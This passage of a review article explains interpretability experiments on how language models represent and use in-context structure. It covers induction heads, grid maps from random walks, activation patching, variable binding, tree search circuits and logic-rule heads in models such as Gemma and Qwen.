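However, each word has its own place on the map, so that place also identifies the word. Shifting "apple" to the place of "bird" may make the model treat the current word as "bird" and retrieve what followed "bird" earlier. The model would then output a neighbour of "bird" without using the map.

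*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Andy Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) proposes this kind of recall. Attention heads called previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever came next. In a random walk, the next word is always a neighbour of the current one, so this gives valid answers without a map.

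When Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads, the probability the model gave to valid words fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid was still visible in the hidden states. Removing 32 random heads lowered the probability only to about 0.85. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30 and also disrupted the grid.

The likely reason is that previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with a neighbour's. To check whether mixing could produce a map, Arditi gave each word a random vector e_i and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

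ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j, summed over the neighbours j in N(i)

After this one step, a plot of the 16 vectors showed a clear grid, so the map could be a by-product of copying. But mixing alone doesn't explain why the map appears only late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Removing induction heads doesn't prove that the map is unused, because those heads might be the part of the model that uses it.

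In a logic problem, copying between statements that share the word "kind" could make the link between them decodable in the same way.

### Inert structure

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use such a map for anything else. The paper calls a representation inert in a given context if a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the model's response. A representation that is inert for one question may still be useful for another.

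The researchers studied three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The words lay on grids or lines of 16 or 25 positions. Besides Dirichlet energy, they measured the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the grid or line. By both measures, the hidden states generally came to match the layout as the walk grew longer, although in some cases the match later worsened.

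The first experiment varied only where the walk appeared. In one format, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated it from the model's prediction. The models reliably chose a valid next word in the first format but struggled in the second. Yet the map was about equally clear in both, and if anything slightly clearer in the second.

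A worse map therefore can't explain the failure, but Arditi's copying account might. An induction head finds a neighbour when the current token is the last word of the walk, but not when the current token is a formatting token.

In the second experiment, the walk was usually followed by ten pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules, and the models performed poorly in most other settings.

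The 40% for one-step rules is only 6.7 percentage points above the 33.3% expected from choosing any neighbour seen in the walk. This shortcut doesn't work for two-step rules, where the two words never appear next to each other in the walk. Success on those rules suggests that the map, or something equivalent to it, had some effect.

When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored over 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. They could evidently learn the rule from examples, so their main difficulty was with the layout. They may not have had a usable map of it for the task, because their representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the example pairs than in the walk. A probe applied only to the walk would miss this difference.

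Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which could reason in writing before they answered. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the researchers described the grid explicitly, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy. All four models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The researchers had no access to the models' hidden states, so the results don't show whether the models formed an accurate map and failed to use it or never formed one.

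### Replacing activations from a paired prompt

Activation replacement, often called activation patching, is the most common way to test what a model uses. Consider the prompts in which Anne is red and in which she is tall, and count anything unprovable as false. The correct answer to "Is Anne smart?" is "yes" for the red prompt and "no" for the tall one. The red prompt will be the donor and the tall prompt the recipient:

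1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save an activation, such as one token's hidden state at one layer or the output of one attention head.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt, but put the saved activation in the same place.
3. Let the model compute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the donor's.

Let D be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. A common measure of the effect is

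effect = (D_replaced − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

An effect of 0 means the replacement did not change the preference, and 1 means the preference moved all the way to the donor's. If D is 4 for the donor, −2 for the recipient and 1 after the replacement, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5.

Copying an activation from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient) tests whether that activation is enough to bring back the donor's answer. Researchers can also copy the recipient's activation into the donor run to test whether the model needs the original activation to give that answer. This second test can underestimate a head's role if other heads perform the same function.

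Some replacements change the answer almost by definition, so they don't show how the model gets from the premises to the answer. Replacing the input vector for "tall" with the one for "red" is the same as editing the prompt, so the answer has to change if the model answers both prompts correctly. Replacing the last token's final hidden state always transfers the donor's answer, because that state determines the prediction.

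Replacing hidden states at late layers is a problem in the debate about random walks. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) paired walks on a grid with walks on a ring that ended on the same word. When they replaced the last token's hidden state in the ring walk with the one from the grid walk at a late layer, Llama-3.1-8B switched almost fully to predicting the word's neighbours on the grid. At layer 30, the switch included pairs of neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring walk. They took this as evidence against simple copying.

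But the saved hidden state came from a walk on the grid, so by layer 30 of 32 it may already have contained a prediction the model had copied from that walk. The effect on unseen pairs emerged only around layer 26, as expected if the model were transferring a nearly finished prediction.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is harder to explain this way. They used separate examples to calculate one general direction from grid walks to ring walks, then pushed the hidden states back along it. This recovered 45% of the difference between the two graphs' preferences, while random directions and shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering worked less well for unseen pairs. They conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the graph.

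### Reading a premise or carrying a conclusion

If a replacement makes the model answer that Anne is smart, the replacement may have transferred the stated fact "Anne is red", the derived fact "Anne is kind" or the final answer. All three lead to "yes" with the red and tall prompts, so the changed answer may show only that the model reads the graph.

To separate them, researchers can use prompts in which each possibility leads to a different answer. The following pair is an illustration, not a published experiment. The recipient prompt is:

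> Anne is tall. Tall people are calm. Red people are quiet. Calm people are late. Quiet people are rich. Kind people are smart. Is Anne late, rich, smart or funny?

The donor prompt has the same layout:

> Anne is red. Tall people are calm. Red people are kind. Calm people are late. Quiet people are rich. Kind people are funny. Is Anne late, rich, smart or funny?

In the recipient, Anne is calm and therefore late. In the donor, she is kind and therefore funny. Suppose researchers replace a hidden state in a middle layer of the recipient run with the one from the donor run:

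| New answer | What the replacement probably transferred |
|---|---|
| Late | Nothing that affected the answer |
| Rich | The stated fact "Anne is red" |
| Smart | The derived fact "Anne is kind" |
| Funny | The donor's final answer |

"Smart" is the answer to neither prompt. The model would get it by taking "kind" from the donor and applying the recipient's rule about kind people. If this happened consistently across many such pairs, it would be good evidence that the model carries a derived fact from one step to the next.

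One ambiguity remains, because the replacement might transfer both "Anne is red" and "Red people are kind", and the model could then derive from them that Anne is kind. Replacing only a small part of the hidden state, such as the directions that encode the derived property, would make this less likely.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies the same principle to problems with two steps:

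y = τ_r(s_d)

Here s_d is the donor's intermediate result, τ_r is the recipient's second step and y is the answer to look for. In one example, the recipient's intermediate result is 2, and its second step adds 3 to give 5. The donor's intermediate result is 12 and its final answer is 11. If the replacement transfers the intermediate result, the new answer should be 12 + 3 = 15. An answer of 11 would suggest that it transferred the donor's final answer.

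The researchers tried this on a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text. They used 16 pairs of problems, eight layers and three positions in the prompt, and none of the 384 replacements produced the predicted answer. This is evidence against the model storing the result in one of those places. But each replacement changed only one token at one layer, so it could have missed a result spread over several tokens.

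### Values that move along a chain

The clearest case of a model carrying an unwritten result comes from a small network trained to read computer programs. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter model on programs such as this one:

> b = 8
> q = b
> z = q
> What is z?

The text never states that q is 8, so that value is the equivalent of a derived fact. The real programs had 16 assignments, most of them irrelevant to a given question, and chains of up to four steps. The trained model was correct on more than 99.9% of new programs.

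For each program, the researchers made a donor copy with a different number at the start of the chain, such as 3 instead of 8. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the donor's and checked whether the model answered with the new number. In the early layers, it did so when they replaced the state at the number. In later layers, it did so when they replaced the state at the "b" in the second line, then at the "q" in the third, and finally at the question.

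After the replacement at "b", the model answered 3 even though the first line still contained an 8, so it was relying on the value it had carried to the second line and not going back to the first. Since the computation at each token can't use later tokens, the model must have carried the value to the second line before it reached the question.

In another test, Wu and colleagues replaced only part of the hidden state. Swapping ten principal components associated with numbers changed the number as intended 92% of the time. Swapping a separate set of 26 components for variable names had the intended effect 87% of the time. The model thus represents a value separately from the name of the variable that holds it.

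The mechanism had exceptions. When the number was in the first line, the model often moved it straight to the end of the program, a shortcut it had learned early in training. In four-step chains, replacements stopped working after the second link, even though the model still answered correctly.

More importantly, every step only copies a value. The intermediate result is always the same as the final answer, so the experiment can't show that the model feeds a result into a new operation. Programs with lines such as "q = b + 1" would allow a stricter test.

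### Search results that move up a tree

The six-layer model studied by Brinkmann and colleagues, which climbs a tree one level per layer to find a path, shows that a small network can also build on its own search results. Their main test, the swap between trees that share a node, is an example of causal scrubbing. It works in the opposite way to ordinary replacement, because success means that performance stays the same:

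recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every answer equal probability. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. For longer paths, the swaps in the last two layers made the model confidently wrong, so those heads must do something different on longer paths.

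On long paths, the model stores pieces of the route at tokens with no further use, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. A probe recovered these pieces with an F1 score of 93. Replacing the hidden states of the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none on paths of five, but it had a large effect on longer ones. The model therefore relied on the stored pieces only when the direct climb was too short.

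This test measured only how much the model's preference for the right node fell. A replacement that made the model follow a route through the donor's stored piece would be better evidence of how it joins the pieces. The model also has a fallback rule of thumb for difficult trees. Its last two layers favour nodes directly below the current one if they have branches of their own. Some of the model's correct steps on long paths may come from this rule.

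What this model carries from layer to layer is a place in a search, not a conclusion such as "Anne is kind".

### One rule in a pretrained model

For large pretrained models, the best evidence concerns how they find premises. In *A Implies B*, four groups of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B find the right rule and fact. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed each group from the set that ran normally, while all other heads kept their activations from a different question:

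| Heads running normally | Role of the missing group | Remaining preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | None missing | 0.94 |
| Without rule-locating heads | Find the rule that the question asks about | −0.97 |
| Without rule-moving heads | Pass that information to the last token | −0.40 |
| Without fact-processing heads | Find the relevant facts | 0.17 |
| Without decision heads | Choose the first word of the proof | −1.11 |

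A value of 1 is the model's usual preference, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the answer to the other question.

The researchers separated the heads' roles by replacing different parts of each head's computation. For the rule-locating heads, the queries mattered, so where these heads attend depends on the question. For the rule-moving heads, only the values (the information a head carries over from where it attends) mattered, so these heads attend to much the same place in both prompts.

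The model therefore carries a result from one stage to the next, but that result is which rule to use. This is strong evidence that the model reads the graph. However, each problem requires applying only one rule, so the problems can't test whether the model carries a derived fact.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes two-step problems. The researchers replaced activations in Qwen3-8B with averages over many prompts. Replacing those at the facts had the most effect in early layers, those at the logical expression in middle layers, and those at the question in late layers. The order was the same for two-step problems. This is consistent with the model combining premises in stages. But averaging removes both the stated premises and any conclusion stored at the same tokens, so the experiment can't show which the model needed.

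### Steps that the model writes down

Models that write out their reasoning can store a derived fact in the text. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied this in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each model kept a list of proven facts. It repeatedly picked facts from the list, chose a rule and added the conclusion to it.

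The models were least certain about which premise to pick, whether to pick another and which rule to apply. For each decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts that differed in a relevant fact or rule. They ranked the attention heads by how well each restored the original choice, then tested the best ones together on new problems. About 3% of a model's heads restored nearly all of the original preference for a premise or a rule, and roughly 60% to 85% of the preference about whether to stop picking premises. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers and more widely distributed.

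One test comes close to checking whether models use derived facts. While the model was writing a proof step, the researchers replaced the step's premise with another proven fact that goes with a different rule. This changed the model's choice of rule, and a small set of attention heads accounted for the change. Since the proven facts can include earlier conclusions, this is good evidence that models use written conclusions to choose their next step.

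This doesn't show that the models derive anything before writing it. The researchers didn't look for the heads responsible for writing a step's conclusion, which is the part of the process closest to a derivation, because the models were usually confident at that point.

Nguyen and colleagues also switched off the important heads for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads. The models' step-by-step accuracy on the artificial problems fell to nearly zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 41% on ProofWriter and 35% on PrOntoQA, close to guessing, though it still wrote in the right format. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect on logical reasoning. Performance on general-knowledge questions also fell, though less severely, so the important heads aren't used only for deduction. The researchers note that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a model in ways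 unrelated to the head's normal role.

A model may write a step and then go back to the original premises instead of using it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* is designed to distinguish these cases. It replaces the activations where the model states an intermediate result and, separately, those at the fact in the prompt that produced it. If only the second replacement changes the final answer, the written step does not affect that answer. The design also includes replacements at random positions as a control.

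### From small models to large ones

The best evidence that models compute intermediate results without writing them out comes from the smallest models. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 450,000 programs in a single format, and Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 150,000 trees. A network trained for only one task can devote all its layers to one procedure. These experiments show that the standard design can learn to carry results forward, but not that a general language model does so when it reads a logic problem.

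Wu's model moves values along the chain before the question appears, whereas the pretrained models in *A Implies B* do little with the rules and facts until then. A large model may therefore work backwards from the question, as Brinkmann's does, and check the starting fact only at the end. It would then get the right answer without ever representing "Anne is kind" in the form that a derived-fact replacement tests for.

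Size also matters among pretrained models. Gemma-2-9B mostly passes information from the fact-processing heads to the decision heads, but in Gemma-2-27B some fact-processing heads affect the answer directly. The larger model works more in parallel, which could make a single intermediate result harder to isolate. The researchers didn't test longer chains, which they say should come next.

Failed replacements in large models should be interpreted cautiously. On four-step programs, Wu and colleagues could trace the value only halfway along the chain, even though the model was almost always right. Replacing one hidden state at a time didn't reveal what the model did after that point.
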